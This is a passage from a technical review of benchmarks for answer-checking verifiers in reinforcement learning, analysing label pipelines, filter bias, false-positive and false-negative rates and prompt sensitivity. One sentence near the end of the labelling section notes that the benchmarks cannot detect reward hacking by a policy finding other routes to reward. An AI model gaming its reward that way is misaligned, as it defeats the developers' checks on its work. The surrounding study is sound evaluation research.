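1. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave a verdict without reasoning first. On three mathematics datasets Math-Verify also voted. If all the votes agreed, Liu and colleagues threw the response out as too easy.
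2. DeepSeek-V3 judged the remaining responses several times, with different prompts and with written reasoning. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training data for CompassVerifier. Some datasets needed an extra round with specially written prompts, such as Chinese prompts for the Chinese version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.
3. People labelled the responses that were still in dispute, and most of the valuable ones went into the test set.

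The test set has seven answer types: multiple choice, numbers, short answers, formulas, sequences, yes-or-no answers and multi-part answers. DeepSeek-V3 assigned the types. Liu and colleagues removed proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers for which the acceptable margin of error was unclear.

VerifierBench has a third label, "invalid", alongside "correct" and "incorrect". It covers refusals, responses that stop abruptly or repeat themselves, and items in which the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong. About 7% of the test set is invalid. The rest is split between correct and incorrect responses in a ratio of about 4 to 6, or roughly 37% and 56% of the test set.

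The third label, "invalid", makes results hard to compare with those from other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to mark a response as incorrect if it broke off before giving a clear answer, whereas Liu and colleagues would label it invalid. Scoring a verifier that can only accept or reject also requires a rule for invalid responses.

#### The catalogue of error patterns

The annotators had to give a reason for every label. Liu and colleagues used these reasons to compile more than 30 patterns of mistakes that language models make when they verify answers. Some of the patterns are about equivalence. Two formulas with the same value normally match, but if the question asks for a simplified expression, the verifier should reject an unsimplified one. In another pattern, the reference lists several acceptable answers, and a verifier may reject a correct response because it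 gives only one of them.

For the training data, subject experts checked 5,000 labelled examples and recorded why the models had failed. Common reasons were that a model misunderstood what the question required, or that different judges penalised the same fault to different degrees. A clustering algorithm grouped the experts' notes into more than 20 categories. Liu and colleagues turned each category into a template describing a type of question and a type of error, and used the templates to create more training examples. They wanted to correct verifiers that reject answers because of their format or accept conceptual errors in fluently written responses.

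### Human-labelled sets from 2026

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,558 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They built Principia VerifyBench, a third set with "VerifyBench" in its name, to find out whether a program or a language model should mark these answers. It contains 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 gave opposite verdicts. Human judges labelled each case by whether the response and the reference represent the same mathematical object. By these labels, o3 was right in 94.05% of the cases.

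o3's score of 94.05% on the cases where it disagreed with Math-Verify is good evidence that o3 is the better checker for such answers, but it doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy. When two checkers disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so Math-Verify had to score the remaining 5.95%, or 10 cases. Both could score much higher on ordinary responses, where they often agree. The set also contains no cases in which both were wrong.

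*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, includes a smaller test of answer checking. It compares the verdicts of several general-purpose judges with human labels on 150 sampled items. The annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Every judge had an accuracy above 0.96, which means at most five mistakes on the 150 items. The sample was large enough to show that the judges were adequate, but it is too small to rank them. *DocScope* uses Qwen3.6-Plus as its judge, partly because it is cheaper than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

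*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses labels from a language model that was given the question, the reference answer and the response. Eleven people then made 3,212 annotations on a random subset, and on average they agreed with the model's labels 97.5% of the time. That agreement is reasonable for training data but would be a problem for a test set, because the best verifiers on VAR also make mistakes on only 2% to 3% of items, and label errors at the same rate would make their scores hard to interpret.

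### What the labelling choices put at risk

GPT-4o wrote some of the responses in VAR, labelled all of them, rewrote mathematical answers and was then tested as a judge. A model that helps to set the labels might score too well on them. This risk looks small in the test set, because people checked every response using a form that showed the question, the response, the reference answer and the range of possible answers, but not GPT-4o's verdict. The training set is more exposed to GPT-4o's mistakes. If GPT-4o made the same mistake under both prompts, and the question wasn't a hard mathematics problem, nobody corrected the label and xVerify was trained on it. The human-checked sets can at least reveal such errors, because they would lower xVerify's score.

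In VerifyBench, by contrast, people made the final decision on every item, but they could see Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's verdict. Four annotators had to label each of 32,000 responses at least twice, or about 16,000 responses per person, so they must have been tempted to leave Llama's verdicts unchanged. There is some evidence that they did not simply do so, because Llama later scored 83.25% as a judge on the finished benchmark. If its verdicts were the same both times, the annotators had overruled it on about 335 of the 2,000 items.

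This does not show how many of Llama's mistakes remain in the labels. Llama was weak on formulas, and the answer to the apparently mislabelled hyperbola question is a formula, so perhaps Llama rejected the unsimplified bound and the annotators let the verdict stand. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that some annotation bias probably remains. They could measure the effect of Llama's verdicts by having people relabel a sample without seeing them. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues give an agreement rate when describing the annotation.

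#### Errors that all the judges share

Sending only disputed responses to people saves a lot of work, but it assumes that models are right when they agree. A wrong answer that all five judges accepted could not enter VerifyBench-Hard. A wrong answer was dropped from VerifierBench at the first step if all three Qwen2.5 models accepted it and, on the mathematics datasets, Math-Verify did not reject it. The three Qwen2.5 models probably share some blind spots because they belong to one family. The judges for VerifyBench-Hard came from two families, with three of the five from Qwen.

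Yan and colleagues observed that larger models tend to accept wrong answers, which makes this more worrying. When several judges share this tendency, some of their false acceptances will be unanimous, and the filter removes these. Nobody can tell from the finished benchmarks how common they are, but people could estimate this by labelling a random sample of the responses on which the judges agreed. Liu and colleagues came closest to doing so when they checked 5,000 examples because they suspected errors in their filtered data.

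#### Wrong references

A label can record whether a response matches the reference answer or whether it is correct, and these can differ when the reference is wrong. Yan and colleagues instructed the judges on VerifyBench to rely on the reference rather than work out the answer themselves. A judge that accepts a correct answer when the reference is wrong loses a point if the label follows the reference. This is a sensible way to test comparison, which is the verifier's job, but a verifier with a perfect score can still reward wrong answers if the references in the training data are wrong.

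Li and colleagues tried to remove such items before any model answered the questions, and Yan and colleagues let annotators remove unsuitable items. Only Liu and colleagues keep such items in the test set, under a separate label, so that developers can see whether a verifier recognises them.

#### Ambiguous questions

Two VerifyBench items show how much a label can depend on interpretation. Both list some animals and their colours, then ask for the colour of an animal whose colour is not given. The reference answers are based on the assumption that animals of the same species have the same colour. For Lily the lion, the annotators accepted a response saying that she was possibly yellow. For Julius the frog, the reference answer is white because the only other frog is white, and the annotators rejected a response saying that the context does not give his colour. The response about Lily at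 least mentions the reference colour, but neither response commits to an answer. A careful reader could object that neither question has a certain answer.

Removing unclear items makes the labels more reliable but the benchmark less informative about cases that people find difficult. Liu and colleagues left out numerical answers with an unclear margin of error, and *AutoVerifier* (2026), a later method for checking answers, notes that recent work on trained verifiers treats such answers as outside the task. A developer who trains a policy on physics or engineering problems will still meet them and have to choose a tolerance without help from the benchmark.

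None of the five main benchmarks includes responses from a policy trained against the verifier under test. Yan and colleagues list a related limitation, that their benchmarks cannot detect reward hacking. The benchmark responses show the mistakes that models make when trying to solve the problem, but a policy in training may find other ways to obtain the reward.

### The benchmarks compared

The balance for VAR comes from the calculation above, and the balance for VerifierBench from its 4-to-6 ratio.

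| Benchmark | Questions | Responses from | Selection of responses | Labels | Correct / wrong (%) | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues | 41 datasets in mathematics, logic and general reasoning | 22 models | Two accepted and two rejected by Llama-3.3-70B per question, then balanced | At least two annotators, who saw Llama's verdicts; a third person for disputes | 50 / 50 | 2,000 |
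| VerifyBench-Hard by Yan and colleagues | Same datasets | 18 open models | Five judges split three to two | At least two annotators, who saw no verdicts; a third person for disputes | 29 / 71 | 1,000 |
| VerifyBench by Li and colleagues | Hand-picked, in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology | QwQ-32B | One per question | Two annotators and a reviewer | 45 / 55 | 3,989 |
| VAR test set | 17 datasets | 15 models | Sample, plus altered copies | GPT-4o twice, then people | About 48 / 52 | 6,122 |
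| VAR generalization set | 7 other datasets | 19 models | Sample, plus altered copies | GPT-4o twice, then people | About 48 / 52 | 6,468 |
| VerifierBench test set | 15 datasets in knowledge, mathematics, science and general reasoning | More than 50 models | Qwen2.5 models, then DeepSeek-V3, failed to agree | Human annotators, with a third label for invalid items | About 37 / 56, and 7 invalid | Disputed cases from 1,325,293 responses |

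## How to read a verifier's benchmark score

Of the 1,000 responses in VerifyBench-Hard, 709 are wrong, so a program that rejected every response would be 70.9% accurate. Yan and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 72.6% and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at 70.6%. With 1,000 items, a score near 72% has an uncertainty of almost 3 points either way, so neither model's accuracy is clearly different from the program's. The program would still be useless in training because it would never give a reward.

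The best scores on the set are higher than these. Yan and colleagues write that the highest is 72.4%, but their table, which is the more reliable source, shows GPT-4o above that figure and a top score of 87.9%.

Compared with rejecting every response in this set, a verifier gains 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for each correct response it accepts and loses 0.1 for each wrong one. GPT-4o's 72.6% therefore means that it accepted 17 more correct responses than wrong ones. Qwen3-235B accepted three more wrong responses than correct ones. The score does not show how many responses either model accepted in total.

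Macro F1 gives a low score to the program that rejects everything. For the wrong responses, its precision is 0.709 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.83. For the correct responses, its F1 is 0 because it accepts none. Its macro F1 is the mean of the two, 41.5%. Zhao and colleagues report that Math-Verify has an accuracy of 76.0% and a macro F1 of 60.2% on the same set. Math-Verify does better than the program on both measures, but its accuracy makes it look stronger than it is.

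### Recovering the two error rates

Zhao and colleagues publish accuracy and macro F1 for 19 verifiers on the hard set but not the error rates. The error rates can be worked out if the set has its published mix of 291 correct and 709 wrong responses. Let TP be the number of correct responses accepted, TN the number of wrong responses rejected and E the number of mistakes. Then

macro F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + E) + 2TN / (2TN + E)], with TP + TN = 1,000 − E.

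For Math-Verify, E is 240, so TP and TN add up to 760. The only such pair that gives a macro F1 of 60.21% is TP = 65 and TN = 695. Math-Verify therefore accepted 14 wrong responses and rejected 226 correct ones. The table gives the same calculation for some other verifiers. Omni-Judge is a trained verifier for mathematics, and the Qwen2.5 models are general-purpose judges with 1.5, 3 and 72 billion parameters.

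| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 (%) | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 70.9 | 41.5 | 0 | 291 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Math-Verify | 76.0 | 60.2 | 14 | 226 | 2.0 | 77.7 | 0.20 |
| Omni-Judge | 67.7 | 59.0 | 140 | 183 | 19.7 | 62.9 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.7 | 66.7 | 284 | 39 | 40.1 | 13.4 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.2 | 72.6 | 178 | 70 | 25.1 | 24.1 | 0.51 |
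| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.3 | 72.6 | 90 | 127 | 12.7 | 43.6 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 77.9 | 19 | 138 | 2.7 | 47.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-o1 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 26 | 86 | 3.7 | 29.6 | 0.67 |

Omni-Judge and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same accuracy, but Omni-Judge rejects most of the correct responses, while Qwen2.5-1.5B accepts 40% of the wrong ones. Their macro F1 scores differ, but Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-72B have almost identical macro F1 scores (72.56% and 72.63%) and make quite different errors. GPT-4o has an accuracy of 84.3%, but it rejects nearly half of the correct responses and almost never accepts a wrong one.

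Readers can't use a verifier's accuracy and macro F1 on VerifyBench to tell its false positive rate from its false negative rate. Half the responses in the benchmark are correct, so swapping the two rates leaves both scores unchanged.

### What the disagreement filter does to the scores

The five judges used to filter VerifyBench-Hard split three to two on every item, so either two or three of them were right each time. The average accuracy of those verdicts must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, however good the judges are.

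The average of the five judges' published scores is about 60.6%, just above the maximum of 60%. At least 30 of the 5,000 verdicts must therefore have changed between the filtering and the test, and the number is probably much higher. For example, if the majority had been right on 60% of the items, the original average would have been 52%, and a net 430 verdicts would have had to change from wrong to right. A model that generates text with some randomness can easily change its verdict on a hard item.

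The filter also lowers the scores of the judges used in it more than those of other judges. Suppose that five judges are each right on 90% of all responses and make their mistakes independently. They would split three to two on 8.1% of responses, and their average accuracy on those would be 58%. A sixth judge of the same quality, not used in the selection, would still score 90%. Real judges make mistakes on many of the same items, so the sixth judge would lose accuracy too and the gap would be smaller. Even so, the filter affects the comparison between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 62.4% in the table by Yan and colleagues. GPT-4o's lead can't be taken as the difference in their ability, because Qwen2.5-72B was one of the filtering judges and GPT-4o was not.

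Filtering a benchmark with a judge model may also lower the scores of related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 pretrained models and found that filtering a test set with one model lowered scores most for models fine-tuned from that same model. The ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model, and the filter tended to keep items on which annotators disagreed. Three of the five judges for VerifyBench-Hard were Qwen models. Qwen3-235B was not one of them, but its low score may partly reflect mistakes it shares with them.

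The results of Zhao and colleagues show a pattern that would fit this explanation:

| Judge | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.05 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.40 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.25 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.30 | 78.3 |

Accuracy rises with model size on VerifyBench, but on the hard set the largest of the four models comes last. It is the only one that helped to filter the data, which may have lowered its score. The evidence for this is weak, because the 72-billion-parameter model is only 19 items behind the 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models may also be more willing to accept wrong answers. When Zhao and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5 judges responses with no content, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted them more often than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did.

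### Different scores for the same model

Zhao and colleagues tested some of the same models as Yan and colleagues on the hard set and got much higher scores. The third model in the table is the 7-billion-parameter verifier that Su and colleagues trained.

| Verifier | Yan and colleagues (%) | Zhao and colleagues (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6 | 84.3 | +11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.4 | 78.3 | +15.9 |
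| Verifier by Su and colleagues | 72.2 | 82.5 | +10.3 |

These differences are several times larger than the sampling error. Zhao and colleagues do not explain them, but their settings make some causes more likely than others.

OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o, so a change in the model could explain its result. Zhao and colleagues list GPT-4o and GPT-o1 with the same version, 2025-01-01-preview, which identifies the API and not the model. But the largest difference is for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with fixed parameters.

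The test items are probably the same in both papers. The accuracies that Yan and colleagues give for Math-Verify on the four answer types of VerifyBench average exactly 66.95%, the same figure that Zhao and colleagues report. They may, however, have copied the number instead of running the program again. The figure is also for the main set, not the hard one.

The prompt is a more likely cause. Zhao and colleagues told their general-purpose judges to answer only YES or NO, and to answer NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". Yan and colleagues told theirs to ignore units, approximation and errors in the working, which encourages acceptance. On a set where 71% of responses are wrong, a prompt that turns doubtful acceptances into rejections will usually raise accuracy, even if the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If GPT-4o accepted 153 correct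 responses in both tests, it must have accepted 136 wrong ones in the test by Yan and colleagues and 19 in the test by Zhao and colleagues. Accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm this, because many other combinations also give 72.6%.

Parsing could also matter if one team counted verdicts its software couldn't read as mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report that they could parse every verdict from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, but they measured this on their own set of 2,500 questions. Another possible cause is which part of the response the verifier receives. When Zhao and colleagues ran the verifier by Su and colleagues, their template labeled the input as only the final step of the solution, and a verifier that reads only that step has less text in which to find the wrong number.

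Rewriting a prompt does not always have a large effect. *AutoVerifier* tests GPT-5.4-Mini with the official prompts of four benchmarks and with a new prompt improved using recurring errors. Accuracy on the hard set was 90.29% with the official prompt and 90.49% with the new one, and the largest change on any of the four benchmarks was 0.89 points. GPT-5.4-Mini is much more accurate on these items than the older models, so it may have fewer doubtful verdicts for a prompt to change.

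This uncertainty is a problem for tables that combine scores from several papers. *AutoVerifier*, which adds small programs for recurring errors to the same model, reaches 92.43% on the hard set. The comparison with 90.49% is fair because the model and prompt are the same. The comparison with CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, a trained verifier that can run calculations, is much less certain. Its score of 91.90% comes from another team's tests and is only half a point lower, while the same model's score can differ by 10 to 16 points between papers. The number of items may also differ. A score of 92.43% is impossible on exactly 1,000 items, and the hard-set scores for GPT-5.4-Mini fit a set of 978.

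The same table shows why a score needs a baseline. Exact matching, which accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference, scores 70.76% on VerifyBench-Hard and 50.55% on VerifyBench, almost exactly what rejecting every response would score. On VerifierBench it scores 61.52%, higher than Math-Verify's 59.92%. Rejecting every response there would score about 60% if the invalid responses were left out, and about 63% if they counted as wrong.

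### What a developer needs beside the score

A benchmark fixes the share of correct responses, but in training that share depends on the policy and the questions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives a formula for precision. If the policy is right with probability p,

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) FPR].

For the same p, accuracy is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR). The next table applies both formulas to the error rates calculated above for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B.

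| Correct responses (%) | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy (%) | GPT-4o precision (%) | Qwen2.5-3B precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.8 | 75.0 | 69 | 25 |
| 29.1 (VerifyBench-Hard) | 84.3 | 75.2 | 89 | 55 |
| 60 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 97 | 82 |

GPT-4o is far more accurate when few responses are correct, and Qwen2.5-3B overtakes it once about half of them are. A verifier's accuracy could therefore fall during training just because the policy had improved. Precision matters more for the reward. When the policy solves 10% of the questions, three out of four rewards from Qwen2.5-3B go to wrong responses. These figures use error rates on disputed items. Both models would make fewer mistakes on ordinary responses, but their accuracy and precision would still depend on the share of correct responses.

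*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a measure that does not depend on the mix of correct and wrong responses. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on correct responses and the accuracy on wrong ones, which equals (1 + J) / 2. The paper chose it for comparing models by their pass rates. If a share p of a model's responses is correct, the verifier reports a pass rate of FPR + J × p, so a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as 5 points when J is 0.5. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B have almost equal balanced accuracy, at 74.9% and 75.4%. Treating them as equal is reasonable when comparing pass rates, but a developer whose policy still fails most questions would see very different rewards from the two. Both error rates have to be published separately, since J only gives their sum.

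A report of error rates should also describe the responses used to measure them. An FPR of 2.7% on answers from 18 models, filtered for disagreement, may not hold for one policy's responses late in training. The report should include the prompt, the exact model version, which part of the response the verifier receives, and how the software treats verdicts it can't parse.

Even a detailed table can be misleading when verdicts are missing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists accuracy, precision, recall and the share of YES verdicts for 52 verifier settings on HealthBench, a medical benchmark without reference answers. The setting at the top of the table, a version of Qwen3-235B, has 100% accuracy and precision but abstained on 99.1% of the items.

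## Small trained verifiers compared with general-purpose judges

Four trained verifiers appear repeatedly in the benchmark papers: xVerify, the 7-billion-parameter model by Su and colleagues, General-Verifier and CompassVerifier. xVerify and CompassVerifier do very well on the benchmarks their own developers built. Their lead shrinks on other teams' benchmarks, where a general-purpose judge is sometimes better.

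### How developers train verifiers

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 14 xVerify models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2, GLM-4 and Phi-4 families. They used several families because judges tend to give higher ratings to models from their own family. They trained with QLoRA, which needs little memory because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Each model was trained for one pass over the 43,204 examples in the VAR training set, of which 15,838 are mathematics and 12,322 are multiple choice. The xVerify models are direct-judgment verifiers, meaning that they output only a verdict.

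Su and colleagues distilled their verifier from a 72-billion-parameter model, meaning they trained the smaller model to reproduce the larger one's verdicts. General-Verifier, from the General-Reasoner project by Ma and colleagues (2025), is also distilled, but it writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Zhao and colleagues trained a verifier, Master-RM, to reject responses with no content.

CompassVerifier comes in three sizes, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues trained it on 96,832 examples. More than half, 54,420, are the responses that the VerifierBench pipeline had set aside for training. The rest are synthetic:

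- 24,294 examples target known errors. DeepSeek-V3 wrote them from 34 of the error templates.
- 18,118 examples teach equivalent formulas. The team put each reference answer into a standard form, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote one to three variants, for example with a rationalised denominator or as a decimal. A symbolic algebra program checked that the variants were equal, and experts reviewed a sample.

Liu and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3 to paraphrase the instructions, and they cut off parts of the long reasoning in some responses so that the verifier would receive incomplete ones.

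Most of the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier's improvement over its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came from training on ordinary labelled responses, which raised the VerifierBench score from 57.9% to 84.0%. Adding only the synthetic formula examples raised it to 86.7%, adding only the synthetic error examples raised it to 86.4%, and adding both raised it to 87.5%.

### Scores on other teams' benchmarks

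On the VAR test set, xVerify-0.5B was 96.85% accurate. GPT-4o scored 96.39% when it answered directly and 96.95% when it reasoned first. The best xVerify model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 97.50%. On the generalization set, which has seven datasets not used in training, accuracy was 1.3 points lower for xVerify-0.5B and 0.8 points lower for xVerify-32B.

These small losses suggest that xVerify transfers well, but the generalization set shares its labelling rules, prompt templates and most of its response-writing models with the training set. Other teams' benchmarks differ in all three. The table gives accuracy on the VAR test set (reported by Chen and colleagues), on VerifierBench (reported by Liu and colleagues), and on the two sets by Yan and colleagues.

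| Verifier | VAR test (%) | VerifierBench (%) | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 96.85 | 79.8 | 82.50 | 78.1 |
| xVerify-8B-I | 97.29 | 80.8 | 91.95 | 83.1 |
| Su and colleagues, 7B | – | 78.5 | 94.00 | 72.2 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | – | 85.0 | 90.00 | 84.6 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | – | 87.5 | 91.75 | 85.9 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | – | 90.8 | 92.55 | 87.9 |
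| GPT-4o | 96.39 | 76.4 | 93.15 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 79.1 | 94.75 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 70.7 | 95.80 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | – | 95.85 | 87.9 |

xVerify-0.5B loses 14 points between VAR and VerifyBench, while GPT-4o loses about 3. In terms of agreement with the human labels, Cohen's kappa falls from about 0.94 to 0.65. (On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1.) VAR also hides the effect of size. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify is only 0.4 points ahead of the smallest one there, but 9.5 points ahead on VerifyBench.

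The smallest xVerify model, xVerify-0.5B, already had a weakness on VAR. On the mathematics part of the generalization set, where about a fifth of the responses are correct, its accuracy was 91.94% but its F1 was only 80.00%. Together with the other tools' scores, these figures imply that it rejected 20% to 25% of the correct responses, compared with 5% to 11% for GPT-4o. Their false positive rates were about equal, between 3% and 5%, so almost all of the difference comes from correct answers that xVerify-0.5B failed to recognise.

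On the ordinary VerifyBench, the best trained verifier, by Su and colleagues, scored 94.00%, behind the general-purpose judges DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and both gpt-oss models. Qwen3-4B, a small model not trained to check answers, scored 92.00%, slightly more than the trained verifiers xVerify-8B and CompassVerifier-7B.

#### Why the hard sets favour trained verifiers

The order changes on the two filtered benchmarks. On VerifierBench, even CompassVerifier-3B beats GPT-4.1, which scores 81.1%. CompassVerifier-32B also leads when verifiers must label invalid responses separately, with 89.4% accuracy against 74.4% for GPT-4.1. On VerifyBench-Hard, CompassVerifier-32B ties with gpt-oss-120b, and xVerify-0.5B beats GPT-4o.

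Part of this comes from the filters, which lower the scores of the judges used in them, here DeepSeek-V3 on VerifierBench and Qwen3-32B on VerifyBench-Hard. The filters also favour trained verifiers as a group, because all the language models used for filtering were general-purpose judges. The filters therefore selected mistakes that such judges make and left out any that only trained verifiers make.

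CompassVerifier has a further advantage on VerifierBench, because Liu and colleagues built its training data with the same pipeline as the benchmark. They made sure the two sets share no items, but the verifier still learned the benchmark's conventions, such as when to reject an unsimplified formula. A general-purpose judge has only the prompt's explanation of these conventions.

The mix of answer types also matters. Of the 1,000 responses in VerifyBench-Hard, 430 answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy by answer type differs from the overall score.

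| Verifier | Multiple choice (of 430) | All other types (of 570) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 398 | 481 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 391 | 475 | 86.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 411 | 468 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 388 | 455 | 84.3 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 410 | 449 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 351 | 446 | 79.7 |
| xVerify-8B-I | 402 | 429 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 324 | 402 | 72.6 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 395 | 386 | 78.1 |

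xVerify-0.5B gets 71 more multiple-choice verdicts right than GPT-4o and 16 fewer of the others. Its whole lead comes from multiple choice, which made up over a quarter of its training examples, some with relabelled or extra options. CompassVerifier-32B and gpt-oss-120b tie only because the first is better at multiple choice and the second is better at the rest.

VerifierBench shows the same specialisation. On the benchmark's multiple-choice responses, xVerify-0.5B judged 95.7% correctly, level with CompassVerifier-3B, but on formulas its F1 was 22.0%, compared with 57.4% for the larger model. The smallest verifier's strength on multiple choice is of little use to a developer who trains on free-form answers, as the Seed team did after converting its multiple-choice questions.

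### Strict and permissive verdicts in four sciences

Li and colleagues compared trained verifiers with general-purpose judges on their own VerifyBench, which covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. They conclude that trained verifiers are more accurate but reject some valid ways of writing an answer, while general-purpose judges accept more variants and are less precise. In one physics item, the reference gives a particle's path as y = (2/3)x − 20/3 and the response gives a valid variant, x = (3/2)y + 10. A verifier has to rearrange one of the equations to confirm that they describe the same line.

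The four test settings combined two verifier inputs (the whole response or only the content of the final box) with two output limits (8 tokens or about 4,000). Models that reason before judging, including General-Verifier, gave no valid verdict within 8 tokens. The results below are for whole responses and the longer limit.

Li and colleagues publish accuracy and recall but not the false positive rate, which can be calculated by first inferring the number of correct responses in each subject. Recall must equal a whole number of accepted correct responses divided by all correct responses, and the published figures fit 362 correct responses out of 999 in mathematics, 343 of 995 in chemistry, 112 of 249 in biology and 876 of 997 in physics. These counts also reproduce the published overall scores for the xVerify model in the table.

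| Subject | Verifier | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | FPR (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | xVerify-8B-I | 81.58 | 55.80 | 4 | 0.52 |
| | General-Verifier | 68.77 | 88.12 | 42 | 0.46 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 85.39 | 80.11 | 12 | 0.68 |
| Chemistry | xVerify-8B-I | 96.28 | 96.50 | 4 | 0.93 |
| | General-Verifier | 75.13 | 88.63 | 32 | 0.57 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 92.61 | 95.92 | 9 | 0.87 |
| Biology | xVerify-8B-I | 89.16 | 91.07 | 12 | 0.79 |
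| | General-Verifier | 73.09 | 85.71 | 37 | 0.48 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 84.34 | 92.86 | 23 | 0.70 |
| Physics | xVerify-8B-I | 92.58 | 92.69 | 8 | 0.84 |
| | General-Verifier | 94.32 | 97.72 | 30 | 0.67 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 96.99 | 98.52 | 14 | 0.84 |

The biology figures are the least certain. The benchmark has about 1,000 biology questions, but the percentages match only 249 responses, of which 137 are wrong. In physics, 87.9% of the responses are correct, so a program that accepted everything would be 87.9% accurate. xVerify-8B is less than 5 points above that, so its accuracy in physics is weak evidence of whether it can detect a wrong answer.

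The pattern that Li and colleagues describe is clear in mathematics. xVerify-8B rejected 44% of the correct responses and Qwen3-14B rejected 20%, but Qwen3-14B made about three times as many false acceptances. The pattern does not hold in chemistry, where xVerify-8B's recall of 96.50% matches the highest of any judge in this setting. In biology, its recall is close to Qwen3-14B's. Missed variants are therefore mainly a problem in mathematics, and to a lesser degree in physics.

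General-Verifier is another exception to this pattern. It is a trained verifier, but it accepted 42% of the wrong mathematics responses, more than any of the Qwen3 judges. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues gave every model the xVerify prompt, which xVerify was trained on but General-Verifier was not.

Some of the published recall figures are unreliable. Li and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a permissive judge because its recall in mathematics was 91.99% with the 8-token limit. With the longer limit, its recall was 47.51%, but its accuracy was almost unchanged. The limit should make little difference because the model gives only a short verdict. The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are also swapped between the two tables, while those for xVerify-8B are the same in both.

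How strict a general-purpose judge is depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and in other tests GPT-4o rejected many correct responses. On the mathematics part of VerifierBench, it had an accuracy of 63.9% and an F1 of 34.9%. Together with CompassVerifier-32B's scores on the same responses, these figures imply that GPT-4o accepted fewer than three in ten of the correct ones. It also rejected nearly half of the correct responses when Zhao and colleagues tested it on VerifyBench-Hard.

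Li and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of verifier, with a general-purpose judge first for its high recall and a trained verifier second to remove false acceptances. If a response has to pass both, the pair will reject every correct response that either one rejects. With xVerify-8B as the second step, the pair could accept at most 56% of the correct mathematics responses. A developer could instead accept whatever xVerify accepts and send only its rejections to Qwen3-14B. On these data, that would accept at least 80% of the correct responses, with a false positive rate between 12% and 15%.

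### Dependence on the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested several models on VerifyBench-Hard with two prompts. One was the prompt that comes with VerifyBench, and the other was their own, or the official prompt for verifiers that had one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored about 63% with the VerifyBench prompt and 78.5% with theirs. These results closely match the model's conflicting scores in earlier papers, 62.4% from Yan and colleagues and 78.3% from Zhao and colleagues, so the prompt explains nearly all of that disagreement.

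CompassVerifier-32B fell from 89.7% to 86.8%, a much smaller change, probably because Liu and colleagues had varied the prompts during training. xVerify and the verifier by Su and colleagues could not follow the VerifyBench prompt at all because they work only with their own templates, which makes their behaviour predictable but hard to change. To accept answers within 1% of a physical measurement, a developer could add one sentence to a general-purpose judge's prompt but would probably need to train xVerify on new examples.

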